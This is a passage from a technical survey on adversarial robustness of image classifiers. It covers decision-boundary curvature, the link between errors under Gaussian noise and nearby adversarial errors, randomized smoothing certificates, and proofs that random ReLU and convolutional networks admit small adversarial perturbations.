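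All these experiments use DeepFool or a similar attack to estimate the distance to a deep network's boundary. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the boundary with a hyperplane and steps towards it until the label changes, so it can overestimate the distance. In the tests of semi-random noise, the tolerated noise and the distance both come from the same kind of search, so overestimating both by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. In the tests of random noise, only the distance comes from an attack, so if the attack overestimates it by 20 per cent, the true ratio of tolerated noise to distance is 20 per cent higher than the reported one.

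### Why a few sharp bends hardly affect random noise

The curvature κ describes the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, but random noise responds to an average. Near the closest boundary point, we can choose d − 1 perpendicular directions along the tangent hyperplane so that the boundary bends independently in each. The amount of bending in each direction is a principal curvature. If the noise moves the input sideways by t₁, t₂ and so on in these directions, the boundary has by then separated from the hyperplane by about

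½ (κ₁t₁² + κ₂t₂² + … ).

For random noise of length s, the square of each sideways component averages s²/d, so the expected separation is about ½s² times the mean principal curvature. Half of all random lines reach the tangent hyperplane within about 1.5√d Δ. At that length, the expected separation divided by Δ is about 1.1Δ times the sum of the principal curvatures.

Suppose the boundary bends in ten directions with κΔ = 0.01 each and is flat in all the others. The sum is 0.1/Δ, so the separation is about 11 per cent of Δ, and a typical random line needs to be only about a tenth longer or shorter than it would for a hyperplane. Bends in opposite directions also partly cancel. Yet each bend exceeds the limit of Theorem 2 for a single line by a factor of about eight million. This calculation assumes that the boundary keeps the same shape over distances hundreds of times Δ, which is doubtful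 for a real network, but it shows how the linear relation can hold when the theorem's condition fails badly.

### Measured curvature

Measurements support this picture of a boundary with a few sharp bends. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, calculated the principal curvatures for LeNet and for NiN, another convolutional network, near 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. The curvature in a direction v along the boundary is

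vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖),

where F is the difference between the scores of the two classes, ∇F is its gradient, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. For both networks, most of the principal curvatures were close to zero and a small number were not.

The boundary curved in largely the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected these directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary was also strongly curved in them near other images. The most curved directions looked like small patches of stripes. Noise within a subspace of 200 such directions changed labels much more often than noise perpendicular to it. An adversarial perturbation projected onto this subspace kept 64 per cent of its length for LeNet and 60 per cent for NiN, compared with 25 per cent for a random vector. If LeNet's boundary were flat, an adversary confined to this subspace would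 need a perturbation about 1.6 times the minimum length, compared with 3.9 times in a random subspace of the same size.

The average curvature of the boundary near natural images was usually negative, which in the sign convention of Paiton and colleagues means that the boundary curves away from the image. Seen from the other side, the same boundary curves the opposite way, so Fawzi and colleagues used the sign of the average curvature to detect images that an adversary had pushed just across the boundary. The sign was as expected for at least 93 per cent of both original and perturbed images on both networks. (The row labels in the preprint's table have the signs reversed.) Detection became less accurate with larger perturbations, since the sign depends on the shape of the boundary very close to the image.

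A deep network's decision boundary can be flat near the images without being flat everywhere. A linear classifier's regions are convex, so any weighted average of inputs with the same label also has that label. For networks trained on ImageNet, Fawzi and colleagues found that a random weighted average of two images with the same label kept that label about 80 per cent of the time, but averages of five or more usually did not.

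*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) found that, in networks with random weights, some principal curvatures of the decision boundary grow exponentially with depth. Flatness is therefore not a general property of deep networks, and the mostly flat boundaries near natural images may be a result of training.

Earlier curvature figures call for some caution. A ReLU network has zero second derivatives at almost every point, so any nonzero curvature reported for one must be an average of slope changes over some distance, and it depends on that distance. Paiton and colleagues also argue that previous curvature formulas were inaccurate, and they checked their own on simple surfaces of known curvature. The formula printed in the 2017 preprint for projecting vectors onto the tangent hyperplane is correct only where the gradient has norm 1.

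Paiton and colleagues used their own formula to measure the curvature of the boundaries of ResNets, a later type of convolutional network, near 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, and found the same overall pattern. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, and in networks with ordinary training the average tended to be negative. The boundary was much more curved in the subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than in random subspaces. It was also more curved between an image and its adversarial version than between two natural images.

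Adversarial training flattened the boundary most near the images, but in random subspaces the difference between the two kinds of training was smaller. This suggests that adversarial training may increase the distance to the boundary while leaving the ratio of random to adversarial noise roughly unchanged. The tolerated random noise would then grow in proportion to the distance. Paiton and colleagues did not measure the ratio.

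### Does a flatter boundary make a network more robust?

Fawzi and colleagues suggested in 2016 that limiting a network's curvature would improve its robustness to semi-random noise. A 2019 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors took up the idea of penalising curvature during training (curvature regularisation). Paiton and colleagues report that networks with more curved boundaries tend to be more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

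The 2016 theorem gives only partial support for the suggestion. If the boundary wraps around an input, flattening it increases the semi-random noise that the classifier can tolerate. In the last row of the table for spherical boundaries, the required length would rise from 4.6Δ to 10Δ. But if the boundary curves away from the input, as it tends to do near natural images, flattening it reduces the noise that the classifier can tolerate. The theorem takes Δ as given, so it does not predict any change in adversarial robustness. A linear classifier's boundary has zero curvature and can still be very close to the data. The link between flat boundaries and adversarial robustness must therefore have another cause, such as a training method that both flattens the boundary and moves it away from the images.

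## What errors under Gaussian noise imply about nearby errors

As described earlier, if the boundary is flat, we can calculate an input's distance from it using how often Gaussian noise changes the input's label. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this to argue that adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect from how often image classifiers fail on noisy photographs.

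### From an error rate to a distance

Their argument concerns the error set, which contains every input that the classifier labels wrongly. They assume that noise does not change the true label of an image. For a linear classifier, the error set around a correctly labelled image is then a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of the hyperplane. If a fraction μ of noisy copies with standard deviation σ falls into this half-space, the formula for Gaussian noise puts the nearest error at a distance of

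−σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose a linear classifier errs on 1 per cent of noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the input, whatever the dimension. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

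The formula also shows how rarely a linear classifier must err in noise to be robust. Ford and colleagues found that changes of length 5 were barely perceptible in ImageNet photographs. To keep all errors farther away than that, a linear classifier would have to err on fewer than one in 10¹⁵ noisy copies at σ = 0.6. Real networks err far more often. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9 per cent of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images.

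### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Deep networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still predicts the distance to the nearest error. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1 per cent of noisy copies. The formula predicts a distance of 2.33 times this noise level. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent.

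The experiment included three CIFAR-10 networks, one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy images and one with adversarial training. It also included two ImageNet networks, trained in the first two of these ways. Most results lay close to the predicted line. The search covered only perturbations of length up to 1, so the experiment does not show whether the relation holds at greater distances.

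For one CIFAR-10 image, the network mislabelled about 1.7 per cent of the noisy copies at σ = 0.05, which predicts an error at distance 0.11. The search found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the mislabelled copies. Each copy was about 2.8 from the original, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network mislabelled it too. A half-space of errors would produce this result, because averaging cancels the noise parallel to the boundary and keeps the shift towards the boundary that all the errors share.

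The prediction can fail badly for a single image. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.25 from the photograph, and a search found one at 0.19. But a search for any wrong label found an image only 0.024 away that the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary with that class were flat, the network would label about 38 per cent of the noisy copies "indri". Either the noise often produced this label as well, or the boundary there is far from flat.

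Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, but training on noise had more effect on the tolerated noise and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, with errors farther away than predicted. A boundary that wraps around the image would have this effect.

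A network for handwritten digits departed much further. Adversarial training had made it robust to small changes in every pixel, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 was 78.2 per cent, compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinary network. The robust network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. If it rounds at the midpoint, an adversary who may change each pixel by up to 0.3 cannot flip any black or white pixel. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 moves about 5 per cent of pixels more than 0.5 towards the opposite colour, which flips dozens of them.

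Ford and colleagues recommend noise as a quick test of proposed defences. They examined several published defences that had only made errors harder for standard attacks to find, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The digit network shows that a defence can also fail this test and still work against the perturbations it was designed for. The link does not extend to every kind of image corruption. Under the strongest reduction in contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 55 per cent of images correctly, while the ordinary one classified 86 per cent correctly.

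Where the formula holds, a short distance to the nearest error and a low tolerance of noise are the same weakness measured in two ways, so adversarial examples need no separate explanation. The formula does not explain why the networks make so many errors on noisy photographs.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Ford and colleagues supplement these measurements with a theorem that holds for every classifier, although it concerns the noisy copies instead of the original image. Let E be any error set that contains a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that the share of noisy copies within distance r of E is at least

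Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ).

This share reaches one half when r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). So if μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. With an error rate of 1 per cent at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 84 per cent lie within 0.33.

The limit is exact for a half-space, so a half-space is the most robust error set of a given probability. The reason is similar to why a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. As an adversary's permitted perturbation grows from zero, the first noisy copies it can push into the error set are those in a thin layer around the set, and among error sets of equal probability, a half-space has the least probable layer.

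In one dimension with σ = 1, the error set of values above 2.33 has a probability of 1 per cent, and so does the set of values more than 2.58 from zero. The noise density at the edge of the first set is 0.0267. The second set has two edges with a combined density of 0.0289, so a thin layer around it is more probable. The first set is a half-space, and widening it by any distance gives another half-space, so its surrounding layer remains the less probable one however far the adversary can reach.

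Ford and colleagues compared this limit with five networks. For each image, they drew 1,000 noisy copies, searched for the error nearest to each copy and took the median distance. These medians were close to the limit, though the true values may be somewhat lower because the search can overestimate distances. A network this close to the limit can become much more robust at noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced the error rate in noise, and Ford and colleagues attribute most of the gain in robustness to this.

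### Common in noise but far from the original image

The inequality does not constrain the distance from the original image. The table compares four error sets that each contain 1 per cent of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions.

| Location of the errors | Distance from the original image | Median distance from a noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond one hyperplane | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Beyond either of two parallel hyperplanes, with the image midway between them | 0.26 | 0.19 |
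| Outside a cube centred on the image | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Outside a sphere centred on the image | 5.71 | 0.17 |

For a half-space the two distances are equal, because noise is as likely to move an image towards the hyperplane as away from it. For the sphere they differ by a factor of more than 30. Nearly all Gaussian noise in this dimension has a length between 5.3 and 5.8, and only the longest 1 per cent falls outside a sphere of radius 5.71. If the errors instead lie everywhere outside a sphere of radius 5.5, about 72 per cent of noisy copies are misclassified, but no perturbation shorter than 5.5 can cause an error.

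Conversely, if there were a tiny ball of errors right next to the original image, an adversary could easily reach it, but random noise would practically never land in it. The error rate in noise therefore puts neither an upper nor a lower limit on the distance from the original image to the nearest error.

A real classifier can be made to fail under noise in a similar way. *PixelDefend* (2017) starts with a network that labels 92.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 87.3 per cent after random changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel. The modified classifier uses a separate model to estimate how plausible each image is, and gives a random label to any image whose estimated plausibility is too low. This affects nearly all the noisy images but few of the originals. The modified classifier's estimated accuracy is 90.6 per cent on the original images and 11.0 per cent on the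 noisy ones. A classifier can therefore perform well on ordinary images and still fail under noise, although this example does not show how far the new errors are from the original images.

The match that Ford and colleagues found at the original images is therefore an empirical result about trained networks. We would expect it if the networks' decision boundaries bend sharply in only a few directions, but no theorem guarantees it.

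### When the data themselves are concentrated

The same kind of argument can apply to the data instead of noise around one image. Mathematicians call a distribution concentrated if any region containing a noticeable share of the inputs lies close to nearly all the others. If a classifier gets a noticeable share of such inputs wrong, most inputs must be close to an error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) describes a series of papers that derive adversarial examples from ordinary test error in this way.

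These papers differ mainly in what they assume about the data. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues place the inputs on high-dimensional spheres, where the most robust error set is a spherical cap. If a classifier errs on 0.1 per cent of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, at least half of all points on the sphere are within about 0.03 of an error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2018) replace the sphere with a general assumption that the data are concentrated. Dohmatob (2018) makes a similar assumption about each class separately.

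*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* makes no use of test error. It assumes that a function g generates each image from a list z of k independent standard normal numbers. Suppose that moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If no label covers more than half of the images, then a perturbation of length at most η can change the label of at least a share

1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²))

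of them. The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in the space of z, with the regions that receive each label in place of the error set. For η = 2L the share is 83 per cent. The limit is tightest when the boundaries between labels are flat in the space of z, even if they are strongly curved in the space of images.

The relative size of a perturbation of length 2L depends on k, the number of random numbers used to generate each image, not on the number of pixels. If the images are scaled to have the same average norm as z, that norm is at least √(k − 1). With L = 1, the perturbation has length 2, which is about 20 per cent of the average norm for k = 100 and 2 per cent for k = 10,000.

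The perturbed images in this theorem also come from g, so they are possible images too. The theorem therefore also applies to the true labels, since they divide the images into classes. If k is large and g is smooth, most images must have a close neighbour whose true class is different. The paper concludes that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, no smooth function of many independent random numbers can generate natural images.

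Dohmatob's 2020 paper also gives a lower limit on the error rate under attack that applies even to classifiers without ordinary errors. If each input of one class is paired with an input of the other, a classifier under attack must fail on at least one member of every pair within the adversary's reach. If it labels the second input correctly, the adversary can move the first input there and get the wrong answer. For equally large classes, the error rate under attack is therefore at least half the largest share of pairs that can be within reach. This limit depends only on how close the classes are to each other.

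### Are real images concentrated enough?

These theorems explain the fragility of image classifiers only if real images meet their assumptions. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar and colleagues proposed a way to check this from samples. They search for a region that contains a given small share of the images and has few other images within a given distance. A classifier that made all its errors in such a region would be robust for most inputs, so finding such a region shows that the data do not force classifiers to be fragile at that distance. Prescott, Zhang and Evans improved the search in 2021 by using half-spaces as candidate regions. They concluded that the concentration of the standard image datasets does not explain why current classifiers are vulnerable.

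Measurements from earlier sections support this conclusion. For the photographs that Fawzi and colleagues used in 2015, the nearest image of the other class was on average more than six times as far away as the decision boundary. Few pairs of images from opposite classes were close enough together for Dohmatob's limit to matter for perturbations just large enough to reach the boundary. Adversarial training also moves the boundary several times farther from CIFAR-10 images, although it makes the network less accurate. If concentration kept the boundary close, a network with more errors would have to be less robust.

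The existence of a robust error set does not mean that a learner can find a classifier with that error set. The measurements show that more robust classifiers are possible for these data, but not how to train them.

### Randomized smoothing

The formula for a half-space can also guarantee that no error is nearby. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to a smoothed classifier built from an existing one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, labels each copy with the original classifier, and returns the most common label.

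Suppose there are two classes and the original classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label with probability p. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation shorter than

σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, this radius is 1.16. The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it applies to networks of any size.

The proof looks for the worst original classifier consistent with p. An adversary moves the input by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The copies with the other label have probability 1 − p before the move, and the worst classifier places them where their probability will rise the most. The ratio of the new density to the old one increases steadily in the direction of δ, so the worst choice is a half-space on that side. Its probability after the move is

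Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) + ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays below one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With more than two classes, the radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the second most common. If these are 80 and 5 per cent and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.62. Treating all the other labels as one would reduce it to 0.42.

These probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for every longer perturbation, some original classifier is consistent with them and makes the smoothed classifier fail. If the original classifier is linear with two classes, smoothing does not change its answers, and the radius equals the distance to its hyperplane. For other classifiers, the guaranteed radius can be much smaller than the distance to the smoothed classifier's nearest error. In the last row of the table of error sets, the formula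 gives a radius of 0.23, but the smoothed classifier's answer changes at about 1.36. The original classifier's nearest error is at 5.71, so smoothing has brought errors closer in this case. If there were instead a tiny ball of errors next to the image, the majority vote would remove it, and the nearest error would be farther away.

In practice we can only estimate p by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate is wrong. With these settings, the largest radius they could certify was 3.8σ, even if every copy received the same label. Certifying a radius of 6σ would take about seven billion copies. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while prediction without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

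The table shows their results on ImageNet. The last column gives the share of images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

| Radius | σ | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained the original network on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean photographs cannot be expected to label noisy ones correctly. The noise must also be far longer than the perturbations it guards against. At σ = 0.25, its typical length is 97 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, about 190 times the certified radius of 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over that photograph changes each colour value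 by only a third of a brightness step.

The radius formula does not contain the dimension, so a fixed radius is less impressive for larger images. Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise per pixel. If we enlarge an image k times in width and height by copying pixels, a classifier can average the k² noisy copies of each pixel, which reduces the noise by a factor of k. The classifier can therefore tolerate a σ k times as large, and the certified radius grows by the same factor.

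*Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes randomized smoothing as the state of the art for certified robustness in the ℓ2 norm. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports negative results about the method as well as extensions to noise that is stronger in some directions. Such noise certifies a region elongated in those directions instead of a ball.

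### Stable under noise but open to attack

Errors under random noise may indicate a nearby error, but finding none in a sample of noise is much weaker evidence that no error is nearby. Sutton and colleagues built a simple model in which an accurate classifier withstands random noise but fails under attack. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, with the centres of the two balls 2Δ apart, and the classifier is the hyperplane halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily when Δ is small, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the flat slice through its centre, so the classifier is almost always right.

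With Δ = 0.1, 3,072 dimensions and inputs spread evenly over each ball, their theorems imply that the classifier errs on at most one input in ten million. An attack of length 0.2 succeeds on all but a similarly small share of inputs. By their bound, random noise of length 1 changes the label with a probability of at most 2 per cent, while direct calculation gives about one in 20,000. Attacks also transfer between inputs in this model, so a perturbation that pushes one input well past the hyperplane will almost certainly change the label of another input from the same class.

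They found the same combination in networks trained on ImageNet. Their attack changed the label of 94 per cent of the images that ResNet50 had classified correctly, and 97 per cent for VGG-19. They tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to ten times the attack's length on each of these images. Only 2.5 per cent of the images for ResNet50 and 1.4 per cent for VGG-19 changed label even once. As on CIFAR-10, this is still more than a flat boundary at the attack's distance would allow.

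Sutton and colleagues also report that training on random noise greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 and hardly reduced vulnerability to attack. Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit from such training, but they used a different measure. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if their attack succeeded with a perturbation of any length up to 5, while Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error. If training moves the nearest errors from 0.2 to 0.4 away, the distance doubles, but the images still count as vulnerable.

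Sutton and colleagues argue from their results that defences and certificates based on random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, because so few samples cross the boundary. This is true if the total length of the noise stays fixed as the dimension grows. But randomized smoothing fixes σ, so the share of noisy copies that cross a flat boundary does not depend on the dimension.

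## Proofs of vulnerability for neural networks

The theorems about concentrated data apply to every classifier, so they cannot explain why a neural network is fragile on data for which a robust classifier exists. Other proofs start from the network. The earliest assume almost nothing about the data, but they assume that the network's weights are random, as they are before training. They show that the decision boundary passes close to any given input, but they do not compare this distance with the size of random noise. Later proofs extend the result to trained networks but need strong assumptions about the data.

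### A random hyperplane through the origin

Fix an input x, and draw the weight vector w of a linear classifier with b = 0 so that every direction is equally likely. The distance from x to the hyperplane is |w·x|/‖w‖, the length of the component of x along w. The argument for random noise considered a random direction and a fixed w. Here w is random and x is fixed, but the calculation is the same, and the distance is

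‖x‖ |v₁|,

where v₁ is one coordinate of a random direction in d dimensions. In high dimensions √d·v₁ is nearly a standard normal number. Half of all random hyperplanes therefore pass within 0.67‖x‖/√d of the input, and 95 per cent pass within 1.96‖x‖/√d. For an input of norm 100 with d = 10,000, these distances are 0.67 and 1.96.

Random hyperplanes are rarely much closer to x than ‖x‖/√d, and only 8 per cent pass within a tenth of that distance. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses this fact to explain why ‖x‖/√d is essentially the best order of magnitude a theorem about random networks can reach.

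The result holds for every input, provided that w does not depend on x and the constant b is zero or small. If b were 10‖w‖, the hyperplane would be about 10 away from the example input instead of about 1. For a random hyperplane through the origin, both claims about adversarial instability are true. The adversarial perturbation has a length of order ‖x‖/√d, and random noise must be about √d times longer, which makes it about as long as the input.

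### A two-layer network with random weights

A nonlinear network behaves like a linear classifier near an input x if it is nearly linear there. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) shows that an adversarial example exists near x if the distance |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is small compared with ‖x‖ and the gradient changes little over that distance. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of this length along it, in the direction that moves the score f toward zero, would bring the score exactly to zero.

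Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, verified the condition for the network

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ·x),

which has k hidden neurons. Each a_ℓ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the entries of each w_ℓ are independent normal numbers with variance 1/d, and ψ is the activation function. The input has norm √d, so ‖x‖/√d equals 1. The numbers below are for ReLU.

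The first step is to find the size of the output. Each w_ℓ·x is a standard normal variable, and its mean square after ReLU is ½. Because the signs a_ℓ are random, the products of different neurons' outputs average to zero. The mean square of f(x) is therefore also ½, so |f(x)| is typically about 0.7, regardless of d and k.

The gradient is the sum of a_ℓw_ℓ over the active neurons, divided by √k. About half of the neurons are active, and each w_ℓ has length about 1, so the gradient's length is also about 0.7. If the network were linear, a step of order 1 would be enough to change the output's sign.

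The remaining step is to show that the gradient hardly changes as the input moves. It changes only when a neuron switches on or off. If d = 10,000 and the input moves by 1 in a fixed direction perpendicular to x, the angle between the old and new inputs is 0.01 radians, and a neuron switches with probability 0.01/π, or about 1 in 300. The gradient then changes by about 8 per cent of its length.

Because an adversary's direction depends on the weights, Bubeck and colleagues prove that the gradient is stable for all steps up to a certain length, not just for a step fixed in advance. They cover the possible steps with a fine grid, bound the change at each grid point, and add up the failure probabilities. ReLU makes this harder because its slope jumps at zero, so the gradient can change even between a grid point and its close neighbours. With high probability, at most 4d neurons switch within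 such a small neighbourhood, and their effect is negligible if k is much larger than d.

Finally, a short lemma shows that if the gradient is stable, a step along it can change the sign of the score. Suppose the step would change the score by η if the network were linear. If the gradient varies by at most 10 per cent of its length along the step, the actual change differs from η by at most 10 per cent. Taking η = −1.2f(x) therefore gives a new score between −0.08f(x) and −0.32f(x), which has the opposite sign to f(x).

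Bubeck and colleagues present their theorems as confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. This is fair for networks with random weights, but the proof establishes near-linearity only for steps much shorter than √d, the norm of the input. Random noise must be about as long as the input to change the label, and the score may vary in complicated ways over that distance. The proof therefore explains why the boundary is close, but it does not show that random noise must be √d times longer than an adversarial perturbation to change the label.

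For ReLU, the same direction gives an adversarial perturbation for nearly every input. Since ReLU(t) = ½(t + |t|), the network is the sum of a linear function with weight vector ½(1/√k)Σ a_ℓw_ℓ and an even function. A step along this weight vector changes the linear function at a constant rate and barely changes the even one. The step needs to be only about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient.

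### More layers and wider layers

In a ReLU network of any depth without constants, doubling the input doubles the output. Hence f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, and the hyperplane where the linear approximation is zero passes through the origin. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, for a fixed input, the gradient has the same distribution as if a fair coin flip had decided whether each neuron was active. Its direction is therefore uniformly random, so the distance to this hyperplane has the same distribution as the distance to a random hyperplane through the origin. Only the claim that the network stays close to its linear approximation becomes harder to prove with more layers.

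Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem in this line, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They avoid that claim by following gradient flow, a continuous path that always runs in the direction of steepest change. The gradient may turn along this path as long as it never becomes short, and they prove that it never does in networks where each layer is much narrower than the one before. The proof requires each weight matrix to map a ball onto a region containing a smaller ball, even after many columns (the switched-off neurons) are removed. Random matrices have this property if they reduce the dimension enough. A trained matrix could have it too, so this part of the proof does not depend on randomness.

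Bartlett and colleagues removed the requirement that layers shrink. Their theorem covers any fixed number of layers, provided the narrowest is wider than some power of the logarithm of the widest. The power in the proof is so large that, with one hidden layer, a largest width of 10,000 and a constant of 1, the narrowest layer would need more than 10²³⁰ neurons. This condition comes from the method of proof, since the experiments of Bubeck and colleagues show the effect at ordinary sizes. They drew 100 networks and 100 inputs per network. With one hidden layer, a gradient step changed the sign of the output for every input once d and k exceeded about 50, and the average step needed did not grow with d or k. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but needed larger d and k before every attempt succeeded.

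All these proofs also require an upper limit on the width, because a grid argument must control many directions at once. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit by checking only the direction the adversary uses. Whether a first-layer neuron is active at an input x depends only on w_ℓ·x, so the part of w_ℓ orthogonal to x is still random, with an exactly known distribution, after we know which neurons are active. This lets them compute the score after the step directly. The result matters because the earlier limits left open whether extreme width might protect networks, which approach a well-understood random function as they become very wide.

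Extreme depth removes the adversarial examples. Each ReLU layer of a wide random network reduces the angle between two inputs, so perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one layer and 60 after two. Bartlett and colleagues prove that with at least d³ layers of sufficient width, the network gives nearly the same score to all inputs of the same norm, with probability at least 0.9. When all inputs share a label, no perturbation can change it. The hyperplane of the linear approximation is just as close in such a network, but the score departs from the approximation almost immediately, so a nearby hyperplane does not by itself prove that a small perturbation can change the label.

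Montanari and Wu point out that this example is special because the network gives only one label. The concentration argument of the previous section shows that if both labels cover a fair share of a high-dimensional sphere, most points on it are close to the boundary. Montanari and Wu suspect that in very deep networks of this kind a single gradient step may fail to find the adversarial examples, even though they exist.

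### Convolutional networks

Image networks are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at every position of the image. Their weights are therefore far from independent, so the proofs above do not apply.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses symmetry instead of linearity. The input is a list of n positions with d channels each (a colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue). Applying the same random rotation to the channel values at every position does not change the distribution of a random first layer's output, so the given input can be treated as a random point among its rotated versions. If the activation functions are odd (ψ(−t) = −ψ(t)), reversing the input reverses the score, so half of the rotated versions have a score of at least zero and half a score of at most zero. An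 isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that nearly every version is close to one with the opposite sign. There can be any number of layers after the first, of any width. A second theorem covers ReLU networks of constant depth.

The guarantee depends on the number of channels. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), the perturbation has a length of at most

τ‖x‖_sp / √(d − 2),

where ‖x‖_sp is the largest singular value of the matrix that has one column of channel values per position. This value can be as large as the norm of the input. For a probability of 90 per cent, τ must be about 9.8, so in the worst case the guaranteed perturbation is shorter than the input only with about 100 channels or more. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for ordinary photographs. The proof also shows only that the perturbation exists and provides no way to find it.

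Daniely and Mehalel use the near-linear argument again to obtain a perturbation of order ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the input dimension, counting both positions and channels. One gradient step finds it with probability at least 95 per cent. The main difficulty is showing that a random convolution cannot stretch any input by more than a constant factor. A Fourier transform separates the convolution into one small matrix for each frequency, and standard results on random matrices bound each matrix.

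Their proof of the shorter perturbation needs more assumptions. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, although they conjecture that the result holds for it too. The number of channels must fall by at least a constant factor from each layer to the next and must exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions in every layer. Common image networks instead increase the number of channels. VGG-19, for example, goes from 3 to 64 in its first layer.

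| Theorem | Network | Activation | Width | Perturbation length | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed depth | ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | ‖x‖/√d, times logarithmic factors | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers | Smooth or ReLU | Below exponential in d; for ReLU, also above d log²d | Order ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed depth | ReLU | Narrowest above a power of the logarithm of the widest | Order ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
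| Montanari and Wu | Fixed depth | Almost any | No upper limit | ‖x‖/√d, times any slowly growing factor | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional, any depth if odd, fixed if ReLU | Odd or ReLU | No upper limit | At most order ‖x‖/√channels, with an extra logarithmic factor for ReLU | No method |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth | Smooth | Channels fall at each layer | Order ‖x‖/√(input dimension) | One gradient step |

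### Do trained networks keep the same scale?

A network with random weights labels images no better than chance, so none of these theorems concerns a useful classifier. We can still compare their prediction with measured distances. The average distance to a random hyperplane is 0.8‖x‖/√d. The average distances given earlier, 0.3 per cent of the image's norm for VGG-19 and 20 per cent for LeNet, are about 1.2‖x‖/√d and 5.6‖x‖/√d.

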